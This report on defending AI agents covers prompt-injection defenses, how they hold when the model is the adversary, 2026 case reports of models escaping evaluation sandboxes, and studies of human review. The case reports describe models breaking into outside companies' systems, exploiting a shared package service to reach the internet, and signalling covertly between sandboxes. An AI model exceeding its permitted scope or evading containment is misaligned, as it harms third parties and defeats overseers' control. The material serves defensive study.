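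Because CaMeL's plan is a program, other software can also check it before it runs. Nikolaou and colleagues translate the program into a map of all the paths it could take and test the map against rules about the whole job, such as a rule that nobody may disconnect a computer from the company network without approval. CaMeL alone might detect a missing approval only at the last step, after doing the rest of the work. The extra check is conservative, so it rejects some safe plans.

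### Labels, permission lists and simpler rules

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), lets the agent choose its actions one at a time instead of following a fixed program, but hides outside text from it by default. The agent can open the hidden text if necessary, but from then on the system treats its decisions as untrusted and blocks many consequential actions. To avoid this, the agent can have a second model answer a narrow question about the text, such as whether an email requests a meeting, and see only the yes-or-no answer.

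The method is called information-flow control, and its labels follow simple rules. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. For confidentiality, each item carries a set of permitted readers, and a combination of items keeps only the readers they have in common. If Ann, Bob and Cara may read one document and Bob, Cara and Dan may read another, the permitted readers of a summary of both are

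{Ann, Bob, Cara} ∩ {Bob, Cara, Dan} = {Bob, Cara}.

One policy uses the labels to permit an action only if untrusted text has not influenced the decision to take it. Another uses them to permit the agent to send data only if every recipient has permission to read it.

With these policies on, no attack succeeded, while 152 succeeded against an unprotected agent. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents using OpenAI's GPT-4o completed when there was no attack.

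| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Chat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

Costa and colleagues emphasize that FIDES beat the ordinary agent by 8 points when both had to follow the policies, but it scored 34 points lower than the unprotected agent. FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent grew to 16 points with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, so part of the loss came from GPT-4o handling hidden data poorly.

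The perfect security score also depended on well-chosen labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company can't know in advance which fields an attacker will use, so it has to either mark more fields, which leaves the agent able to complete fewer tasks, or mark fewer and risk missing one that an attacker uses.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, consider it unfair to compare restricted agents with an unprotected one, because many companies make an unprotected agent ask a person before each consequential action. When no person was available, an ordinary agent under that rule completed 24.3% of AgentDojo's tasks, while FIDES completed 50.1%. A version that told the agent about the policies, so that it could take them into account when planning, completed 59.1%. A company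 that would otherwise require approval for each such action can therefore get more work out of an agent by restricting it.

The same team tested web browsing. Injections diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the website, but never diverted the restricted agent, which completed at least as many tasks. The tasks were easy to protect, though, because the agent had to post a comment or upvote a post, and could do either without reading what strangers had written.

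*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) is closer to a conventional permission system. A language model reads the user's request and writes a list of permitted tool calls, and software blocks any call that isn't on the list. The list can be as specific as allowing messages only to the user's own account. The model can propose changes to the list as the work proceeds, and a solver checks whether the new list would allow anything the old one did not. If it would, the change needs approval. Otherwise, it takes effect at once.

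Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on a second benchmark from 70.3% to 3.9%, with little effect on task completion. These tests imitated a careless user by automatically approving every expansion of the agent's permissions. When a person reviewed the initial list of permissions and each expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Attacks rewritten by Ma and colleagues succeeded more often, in 7.7% of cases against Progent on GPT-4o-mini. Ma and colleagues also measured a loss of up to 7 points in task completion. Progent evidently protects less than CaMeL but lets agents complete more tasks.

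It is also easier to add to existing products. Shi and colleagues connected it to several, including the coding agent OpenHands, and the attack success rate fell to around 1%. One version requires no change to the agent's own code, but calls to the agent's built-in tools don't pass through it, so it can't control them and lacks what Saltzer and Schroeder call complete mediation.

A company may be able to avoid some of these mechanisms by giving its agent a narrower job. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They propose six patterns for more limited agents, each meant to stop untrusted text from triggering any consequential action after the agent has read it.

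| Pattern | Restriction | What injected text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed set of actions and never reads the results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading outside text | Change the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Cause a wrong answer about its own document |
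| Dual LLM | One model plans, and another without tools reads | Change values that the planner passes on unseen |
| Code then execute | The planner writes a complete program, as in CaMeL | Change values or content that the policies do not check |
| Context minimization | Software deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the action, but not the reply |

The first pattern suits a customer service bot that only has to find the right link. A coding agent needs a more permissive pattern because it has to read and respond to error messages.

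Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have no more than two of three properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision. For example, an email assistant that reads strangers' messages and has access to a private inbox might be allowed to write only to trusted recipients. An agent can also switch from one pair of properties to another during a session. It might browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it gains access to internal systems.

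### When the model is the adversary

An outside attacker can influence an agent only through text it reads, so designers can mark that text and keep it from affecting the agent's decisions. A model that works against its overseers needs no such text, because it can make a harmful decision itself when it receives the user's genuine request.

CaMeL's protection of the plan fails if the planning model is untrustworthy. Kolluri and colleagues state that CaMeL and FIDES both assume the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy. An untrustworthy planning model can write a program that sends the project plan to a stranger, and the interpreter will run that program as written until it reaches the policy check.

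A rule that the recipient must be a permitted reader of the document would still stop the transfer. A rule that the recipient's address must come from a trusted source would not, because the address is now part of the planning model's program, which counts as trusted. In the tests by Kolluri and colleagues, an agent could send data if it satisfied either kind of rule. A company that distrusts its model would have to require a permitted reader every time. This is less convenient, since a user who wants to send the document to a new contact would first need someone to add that contact to the list of permitted readers.

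Garby and colleagues give a computer-checked proof of a general version of this result. Even if an adversary fully controls the model that writes the plan, the plan can act only through the tools that the company provides, and every sensitive tool checks labels before it acts. The guarantee requires developers to label data sources correctly and put a check on each sensitive tool. It does not cover plans that use an override to reclassify untrusted data as trusted. Ordinary work sometimes needs the override, so the software around the model has to restrict its use.

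Progent's permission lists protect against an untrusted model only if the model cannot influence them. In most of the experiments, a language model wrote the first list and the system accepted it automatically. A model working against the company could include excessive permissions in that list, and the solver would not flag them because it checks only for later expansions. The version in which a person reviews the first list avoids this if the person notices the excessive permissions.

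The Rule of Two changes more when the model itself is untrusted. One of Meta's examples is an internal coding agent that may both access live systems and change them, provided that filters keep untrustworthy material out of its input. This is reasonable if the danger comes from outsiders, but an untrusted model with those abilities could do harm even if its input were clean. For such a model, a company could count the first property, exposure to untrustworthy input, as always present and allow only one of the other two without supervision. Meta doesn't claim that the rule covers this case, and it lists excessive privileges and agents' own mistakes among the problems the rule does not solve.

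Kolluri and colleagues told the agent about the policies. An honest agent uses this information to find a permitted way to finish the job, but a hostile one can use it to look for harm that the policies permit. Limits for an untrusted model therefore have to work even when the model knows them.

Several designs from 2026 start from this assumption. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) treats the agent itself as the adversary. A planner drafts each action, a gate decides whether to allow it, an executor rechecks the authorization before running it, and an auditor reviews the log. The agent can't alter the gate, its policy or the log. The system has 1,635 lines of code and 17 rules, few enough for a person to inspect, as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. Its weak point is that in interactive use the model can ask a person for wider access, and the person may be persuaded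 to grant it.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) likewise makes no assumption about how the model reasons, but its guarantee does not cover harm that the policy permits. *AgentCap* (2026) has the same limit, and its checking tools cannot make up for a policy that grants too much.

Testing these designs requires a different method, since a staged injection may fail to fool the model. Muruaga, whose permission system sets a budget for each session, simulated a compromised model by inserting AgentDojo's harmful tool calls directly into the agent's work, so the test depended mainly on the software around the model. The restrictions reduced task completion by 8.6 points in interactive use. This kind of test can show that the software enforces a policy but not that the policy is a good one, because the benchmark's designers had already thought of the inserted calls, while a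 hostile model would search for harmful calls that the policy allows.

For the coding agent, a policy restricting who can read the customer database would protect it even if the model were hostile, but no label shows whether the model sabotaged the code it delivered.

### Lost tasks, policy writing and growing permissions

A safe agent ought to refuse some of the lost tasks. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right actions depend on text the agent has to read. They do in only 5% of the office tasks, but in over 40% of the banking and chat tasks. In many of the banking tasks, the user tells the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocks most of these, as it should under its policies, because it can't distinguish a genuine instruction in the file from a planted one.

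Such tasks are also the most exposed to attack. Ma and colleagues looked separately at requests where a document determines the action, such as a request to do everything on an online to-do list. With no defense, standard attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of these cases, compared with at most 64% where the user had named the action. "Fix the bug in this customer's report" is one such request. A company could have an engineer read the report and restate the problem in a trusted request, but this would take some of the engineer's time.

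AgentDojo may understate these losses. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested defenses on more open-ended tasks. Most defended agents still completed more than half of their AgentDojo tasks under attack, but on the new tasks every defended GPT-4o agent did much worse than the undefended one, which completed about half. The defenses included a model trained to resist injections, so the drop was not limited to agents with restricted permissions.

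*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) measured how much computing the two main designs, CaMeL and FIDES, add to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, and the FIDES version used 29.6 times as many. FIDES sends the planning model the full history at every step, whereas CaMeL plans only once.

Writing policies takes skill. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without settling which actions it may take there. Somebody therefore has to decide what each task permits. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes manual policy writing for Progent as error-prone, even with tools that look for contradictions. Letting a model write the policies saves effort but introduces its own mistakes.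 On Progent's second benchmark, most failures involved harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues think that a person who did not already know which tools to trust would also have struggled to tell them apart. Rules written by people who did know reduced attack success to zero.

Even a correct policy does not prevent every attack. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies three gaps that matter to businesses: trust in the user's first prompt, manipulated output, and side channels such as timing. An employee can unknowingly paste an attacker's text into a request, and CaMeL would treat that text as a trusted instruction. Lampson described the side-channel problem in 1973.

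Permissions also tend to grow as work proceeds. In an example from Progent, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email. At first the agent is only allowed to search for that email. The task turns out to be summarizing recent messages, so the agent needs permission to read them and post the summary. Both expansions are reasonable, and on AgentDojo only 6% of policy changes were expansions that needed approval. But a company running thousands of tasks would still get a steady stream of approval requests, and a series of reasonable approvals can leave an agent with far more access than anyone would have granted at once.

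*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) uses a budget to limit how much an agent's authority can grow. Each agent has a normal and a maximum level of authority. A credential service outside the agent's control grants temporary increases and deducts them from the budget, which limits the extra authority over any period, however the agent behaves. The guarantee covers only credentials that the company has declared, so it would not cover a forgotten key.

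## Case reports on sandboxing at AI laboratories in 2026

The experiments on permission limits took place in simulated offices and banks, where failures hurt nobody. In 2026, several AI companies reported that real sandboxes had failed, and in most of these cases their models then broke into other organizations' computers. The models were usually being tested on how well they could attack computer systems. For such tests, companies switch off the filters that normally block hacking, because the filters would hide what the model can do. The sandbox then has to prevent nearly all of the harm.

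### A sentence in place of a barrier

Anthropic has disclosed four incidents, all in exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. In each one Claude, Anthropic's model, had to break into a fictional organization's computer and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the setup, and the machines were online.

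While searching for its target, Claude found real systems and attacked them. Claude Opus 4.7 accessed the systems of a company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, giving it access to a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application but stopped once it concluded that the company was real. The fourth incident, in January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

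The barrier was missing in each of these cases, so none of the models had to defeat one. A sentence in the prompt stood in for it. That sentence was weaker than an ordinary administrative control, such as a rule, because it didn't tell the models what to do and only described their environment, incorrectly. It may even have made matters worse by giving the models a reason to think that the systems they found were part of the exercise. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks its testing partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording is an instruction, so it still applies when the barrier has failed.

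Better instructions would probably have helped, but not enough. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The researchers also built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and two newer models did so in about 30%. Anthropic warns that models may behave differently in the real world than in a simulation. Even so, a 30% rate would be too high for a company that runs such tests thousands of times.

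Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. The claim is convincing for these four cases, because the models used a connection that was already open. But the cases don't show whether a sealed sandbox would have contained the models if they had tried to break out.

Isolation also can't help when testers open the connection on purpose. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet during tests for which the institute had deliberately given it access. In a case closer to Anthropic's, a model that Meta was developing hacked an outside system after an independent testing company left internet access open by mistake, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). The Indian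 Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had also broken into real companies during testing.

Anthropic and Meta each relied on a barrier that another company had set up. Anthropic had been strengthening its internal security since April, months before it learned of the incidents, but says this work did not cover evaluations, especially those that outside companies ran. The access list in the earlier example failed in a similar way, because the people responsible for the limit could not see how others were working.

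### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic found its incidents only because OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had broken out of a sandbox. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its records for similar cases. It stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had identified three incidents by the next day. Until then, neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known that the machines were online. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions either.

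This first search covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The three incidents accounted for six of those runs, or about one in 23,500, so a spot check of a few hundred would almost certainly have missed them. Even the full search was incomplete, because the AI agent it relied on overlooked a set of runs with internet access. Staff found the January incident in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems.

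Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, picked out 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

It is somewhat reassuring that the search found all four incidents, but Anthropic already knew about them, and a search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen. A model that wanted to hide its internet access might also leave fewer signs for the first scan to find. Anthropic saw no attempt at concealment in the four incidents, but a search like this finds unconcealed incidents most easily.

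Anthropic ran its current monitors on the incidents. The type that reviews transcripts afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, but monitors that block actions as they happen would have caught it.

### The service next to the sandbox

At OpenAI, models broke out of their sandbox. According to OpenAI's technical report, they were taking a test of hacking skill in an environment with no direct connection to the internet. OpenAI let them fetch software packages from a service on its internal network that many other jobs also used. The models found previously unknown flaws in this service and used it to reach the internet, where they looked for the answers to the test. Between July 11 and July 13, their search took them into the live systems of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data.

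The agents were formally permitted to fetch packages and do little else outside their sandbox. But their actual reach, the set *R* in the earlier bound, included anything they could make the package service do. OpenAI successfully blocked direct internet access, but that was only one of the routes out of the sandbox.

The history of this service allows a rare comparison between repairing a hazard and removing it. Agents had already used it to get onto the internet in May, and an OpenAI team saw instances of unauthorized access around then. On June 27, a security alert led staff to the hacking test, but they decided they did not need to stop it. On July 5, after the agents' heavy use had knocked the service out, responders discovered that the agents had taken control of it. OpenAI withdrew a shared credential from new jobs, blocked the known flaws, restricted the requests agents could make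 to the service, and restarted the tests on July 7. The next day, agents got back online through a different flaw in the same service. After the breach, OpenAI removed the service from the research environment.

The removal dealt with undiscovered flaws as well as the known ones that the repair addressed. One episode is not enough to estimate how often such repairs fail, and OpenAI had to find another way to supply packages, which may have flaws of its own. Still, the repair lasted only a day, and the episode closely fits Kletz's advice.

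On July 19, OpenAI's security tools raised the alert that exposed the breach. By then the agents had been online for eleven days, and Hugging Face had announced the break-in three days earlier. OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, although OpenAI made the estimate in hindsight, and staff had not stopped after an earlier alert in the same series of tests.

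OpenAI also found a hazard in the test itself. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another on a message board they had improvised from the package service. An agent that cannot succeed by the intended route has more reason to look for another. Anthropic now tells its partners to confirm that every exercise has a solution before they run it. Removing impossible tasks is an easy form of elimination, but it removes only one motive for breaking out. An agent with other motives would still have the ability.

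### August's rules and September's failure

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, said the company could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the most dangerous level of hacking skill in its safety policy. Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety concerns, and that the company denied it was reacting specifically to the Hugging Face breach.

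OpenAI stopped research jobs in which its leading models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, then reviewed each job to decide whether it could resume. Jobs involving Astra had to meet the strictest rules, and many stayed on hold until engineers moved them to safer environments. The new design puts one layer of network controls around each sandbox and another around the larger cluster of machines. It is also meant to stop a job, or a service that an agent has taken over, from changing its own network limits.

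On September 20 an agent got out of its sandbox again. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) describes a training task in which the agent was supposed to search a stored copy of the web. The agent instead used a gap in the network filtering to reach a public chatbot on the live internet. OpenAI had written a safety case (a structured argument that an activity is acceptably safe) for this training. It assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

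Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that a monitor flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown that should have followed failed, and the model ran for about another two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports the failed shutdown. A calculation that includes only the monitor's miss rate would count this as a success, even though the detection did not stop the model.

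The live web was still within reach, as the old needles were in the hospitals that kept them. A stored copy replaces the live web only if every route to the live web is closed, so this substitution depends on an engineering control.

Kahn (2026) points out in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face breach were insufficient. This time the company stopped all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which would require structured safety documents before any leading model's reinforcement learning run (training by reward) continues. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Even an imperfect document is useful here because somebody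 can test a claim such as "The model cannot reach the live internet" before training starts.

### Training offline

The pause ended on October 1. Later that month, OpenAI announced that all training of its most advanced models would use only the stored web until it had better safeguards (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*). Anthropic had cut live internet access from all its internal evaluations on October 9.

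Before relying on the new environment, OpenAI had teams of its strongest models attack it. The models tried to get online, cross internal security boundaries and pass messages between tasks that were supposed to be separate. Some escaped from the small virtual machines that served as sandboxes. Others signaled from one machine to another, a case of the confinement problem Lampson described. OpenAI sent fixes to the projects that maintain the affected software and added monitoring for the hidden signals.

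The agents found no easy way out that OpenAI's monitors would miss. This is a weaker result than finding no way out, because it relies on the monitors as well as the barriers. OpenAI responded to the hidden signals partly by improving detection. The company expects future models to find flaws it does not yet know about.

OpenAI's tests cannot be completely isolated, because they need some outside connections to run and to let the company watch them. Monitoring can therefore weaken isolation slightly, since an agent might misuse the connection that carries data to the monitor. Anthropic's rules for its partners allow a single connection, to the service that runs the model, and keep the access keys for it outside the sandbox.

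### The remedies by level

The two companies made many of the same changes. The table sorts the main ones by the hierarchy of controls and the principles of inherently safer design.

| Remedy | Company | Level or principle | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the package service | OpenAI | Elimination | The replacement has flaws of its own |
| Stored copy of the web | OpenAI | Substitution | A route to the live web stays open |
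| Fewer accounts with standing privileges | Both | Minimizing | A remaining account can do more than it needs to |
| Fewer shared services | Both | Simplifying | A forgotten service still connects two environments |
| Layered isolation | OpenAI | Engineering control | One flaw defeats several layers |
| Blocking outgoing traffic by default | Anthropic | Engineering control | Somebody adds a careless exception |
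| Checking the sandbox before each test | Anthropic | Administrative control | A tester skips the check |
| Stating the permitted scope in the prompt | Anthropic | Administrative control | The model ignores it |
| Monitors with power to stop a run | Both | Active protection | The monitor misses the act, or the shutdown fails |

Some of these remedies depend on others. The stored copy of the web needs a sound network barrier, and the barrier is easier to check when fewer shared services pass through it.

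Layers of isolation, like monitors, add less protection when they share weaknesses. OpenAI's technical report calls for controls that are independent of one another, and warns that security gaps often come from several unrelated changes made over days or weeks. Two layers that the same team configures with the same tools may therefore be less independent than they appear.

The remedies also apply mainly to research. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into three stages. OpenAI relies on sandboxes to contain the model during research, then emphasizes alignment tests and close monitoring when staff start using it, and protection against large-scale misuse and misalignment after public release. A model in use needs real files, accounts and connections, so the company has to give up some of the isolation it can require during training. The coding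 agent is in the later stages, where its company can copy many of these measures but cannot keep the agent's work offline forever.

### What the measures cost

OpenAI says that monitoring takes roughly 20% extra computing power, and that the share varies widely between jobs. If running the agents cost $10 million a year, monitoring them would add about $2 million, and the bill would grow with the amount of work they did.

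OpenAI gives no comparable figure for isolation. It reports heavy engineering work and delays to research, along with the two-week pause in August, the eleven days in September and October, and the hundreds of billions of tokens its agents used to attack the new environment. Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. That effort began in April, so not all of it was a response to the incidents. Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks in the summer.

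These numbers don't show which kind of protection is cheaper. Most of a sandbox's cost probably comes from building it, while a monitor uses computing power for as long as the agent runs. But sandboxes also need maintenance and testing, and models that cannot use the live web are less useful to researchers. A company that isolates its coding agent from the start would at least avoid the expense of rebuilding environments already in use.

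### Accounts from the companies involved

Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies describing their own failures. They have reasons to present a failure as understood and fixed, and sometimes to stress how capable their models are. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* cites the Hugging Face breach in support of its policy proposals. These incentives don't make the reports false, and the reports include much that is embarrassing to the companies. OpenAI disclosed that staff had let the test continue after the June alert, and Anthropic disclosed that it had relied largely on a single layer of defense.

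Anthropic's account also changed. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had concluded that the models had disregarded evidence that they were on the real internet and had acted recklessly to finish their tasks. Anthropic says it should not have relied on Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. The finding about the open connection did not change, and it is easier to verify because it concerns how the machines were set up rather than what a model was thinking.

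Outsiders have had some access. OpenAI asked the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings, and METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, assessed the models' behavior. Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents independently. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the incident period and lets employees share confidential information with METR. It initially lasts eight weeks, and the two organizations can extend it.

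Case reports are also little help in estimating how often sandboxes succeed, because people don't write them when nothing unusual happens. Anthropic partly addressed this gap by searching recent evaluations that had run inside its own sandbox software. It found no case of a model breaking through to outside resources. It did find several configuration errors that models had used, but none led to harm outside the sandbox.

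The companies describe models trying to finish their assigned tasks. A model working against the company might wait for a better opportunity or take more care to leave no trace. The incidents are therefore better evidence that sandboxes can fail than that the repaired sandboxes are strong enough.

### Finding out that a barrier has failed

A structural limit works without judging the model's behavior, but the company still has to notice when the limit fails. If a connection is open by mistake, work inside the sandbox continues normally, so nobody complains. Saltzer and Schroeder predicted in 1975 that any fault that wrongly allows access would go unnoticed in this way, and Anthropic's open connections fit the prediction.

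How long a sandbox fault lasts depends on how often staff check for it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a configuration error opens the coding agent's sandbox once every two years on average. If staff inspect the sandbox every six months, each error lasts an average of about three months, and the sandbox is open about 12% of the time. With daily checks, the average falls to half a day, and the sandbox is open less than 0.1% of the time. Anthropic has a stricter rule for its partners, who must verify the configuration before every evaluation.

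This kind of detection is much easier than recognizing sabotage. A small program inside the sandbox can try to contact a server that the company owns on the internet. If it succeeds, the sandbox is open, and the agent's run should not start. If the check happens before the agent starts work, the agent cannot influence the result. When software enforces the check, it is no longer an administrative control that a busy tester can skip.

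Such a check would probably have revealed Anthropic's problem, because the connection was open. It would have been less useful against OpenAI's July breach, because the agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about, and an ordinary attempt to connect would have failed as intended. Flaws like these can be found in advance only by looking for them, so both companies now have their models attack their own sandboxes. Anthropic asks its partners to do the same with the model they are about to test, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox. A failed attack shows only that this model did not find a way out in the time it had.

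The company therefore also needs to be able to stop an agent that gets out of its sandbox. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI now stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, and that it can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That would be much faster than the two and a half hours in September. But the 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order, and in June the staff who investigated the alert decided not to give it.

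## Studies of human review and manual shutdown

In June, OpenAI staff looked at an alert, judged that nothing serious was wrong, and let the hacking test continue. An engineer who approves an agent's next command makes a similar judgment. Human review is therefore a form of detection. Software can force an agent to wait for a person's answer, but this helps only if the person notices what is wrong with the request. Researchers have measured how often people notice problems for decades, mostly at airports, in flight simulators and in hospitals. AI companies now publish figures for people who supervise coding agents.

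### Rare targets

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search images in a mock baggage-screening task. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

Professional training doesn't remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport security officers. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added test mammograms to radiologists' ordinary work, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. In a session where half of the images showed cancer, they missed 12%.

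Sabotage by an agent could be much rarer than the targets in these experiments. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the prevalence of targets in cancer screening and baggage checks well below 1%. In the invented example at the start, sabotage made up 0.01% of the coding agent's changes, a hundredth of the lowest rate that Wolfe's volunteers faced. Miss rates at that level are hard to measure because a volunteer would have to check about 10,000 images to see one target.

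Baggage screeners also face people who hide things on purpose. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate of up to 95%. That figure comes from undercover tests in the United States in which the testers chose how to conceal mock weapons and explosives, so it reflects concealment as well as rarity. Reviewers of a hostile AI agent would also have to find misbehavior that is both rare and deliberately hidden.

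Psychologists disagree about why people miss rare targets. Caruso and colleagues study the effect as a shift in criterion, which is how much evidence a person wants before reporting a target. People who rarely see a target come to expect none, so they report fewer real ones and also raise fewer false alarms, as an automated monitor does when its threshold is raised. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses mainly to lapses in attention. They had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. Telling reviewers to report anything doubtful might correct a shifted criterion, but it won't help reviewers whose attention has wandered.

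Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including slower responses and two people searching together. Only one raised detection, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. That remedy mixed in bursts of trials with frequent targets and gave people feedback on their answers during the bursts. It also increased false alarms, as expected from a shift in criterion. A company could imitate the bursts by planting harmless staged sabotage in the review queue, but results from medicine are discouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that screening with inserted test cases detected no more cancers than screening each image twice.

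Automated screening can raise the share of real cases among those people review. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers of detection that come before any human response. In the invented example, staff who read only the flagged changes see about nine real cases in 1,000 alerts, which raises the prevalence from 0.01% to 0.9%. With the stricter alert threshold, they see six in about 106, or nearly 6%. However, staff never see the sabotage that the automated layers missed.

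### Automation bias

People who review an agent's actions often see a machine-generated assessment of them, such as the agent's explanation of a command. Automation bias is the tendency to accept such an assessment when other evidence contradicts it, or to overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested how a computer aid affects people's errors in a simulated flight task. Some students watched the instruments unaided, while others had an aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it in about 65% of cases, even though fully reliable instruments showed that it was wrong.

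Experience partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%.

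These experiments may exaggerate the problem, since they were designed to provoke errors. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) estimated in a systematic review that wrong advice from a clinical decision aid raised the risk of a wrong decision by a more modest 26%. But the aids in all these studies made mistakes without trying to deceive anyone. An agent working against its overseers could describe a destructive command as routine maintenance and choose its wording to persuade. Reviewers are safer relying on facts computed by ordinary software, such as which files a command will delete and where it will send data.

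### Dismissed alerts

OpenAI has a monitor for its long-running agents that can pause a session and ask the user to review it. If the alarm was false, the user can let the agent continue. Hospitals have for years used similar prescribing software, which warns doctors about drug interactions and allergies but lets them override the warnings.

Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. Nanji and colleagues (2014) examined about 157,000 alerts from outpatient care over three years and found that clinicians overrode 52.6% of them. The researchers judged about 53% of the overrides they assessed to be appropriate.

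Overriding an alert can therefore be correct. Many alerts don't apply to the patient, and a doctor who obeyed them all would withhold useful drugs. But the useless alerts seem to reduce attention to the useful ones. Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder they received during a patient's visit. Similarly, if the company with the coding agent lowered its monitor's threshold, more alerts would reach its staff, who would probably give less thought to each.

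### Approving prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally let the model read files freely but required the user's approval before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) says that "approval fatigue" appeared within weeks and that users approved about 93% of the prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

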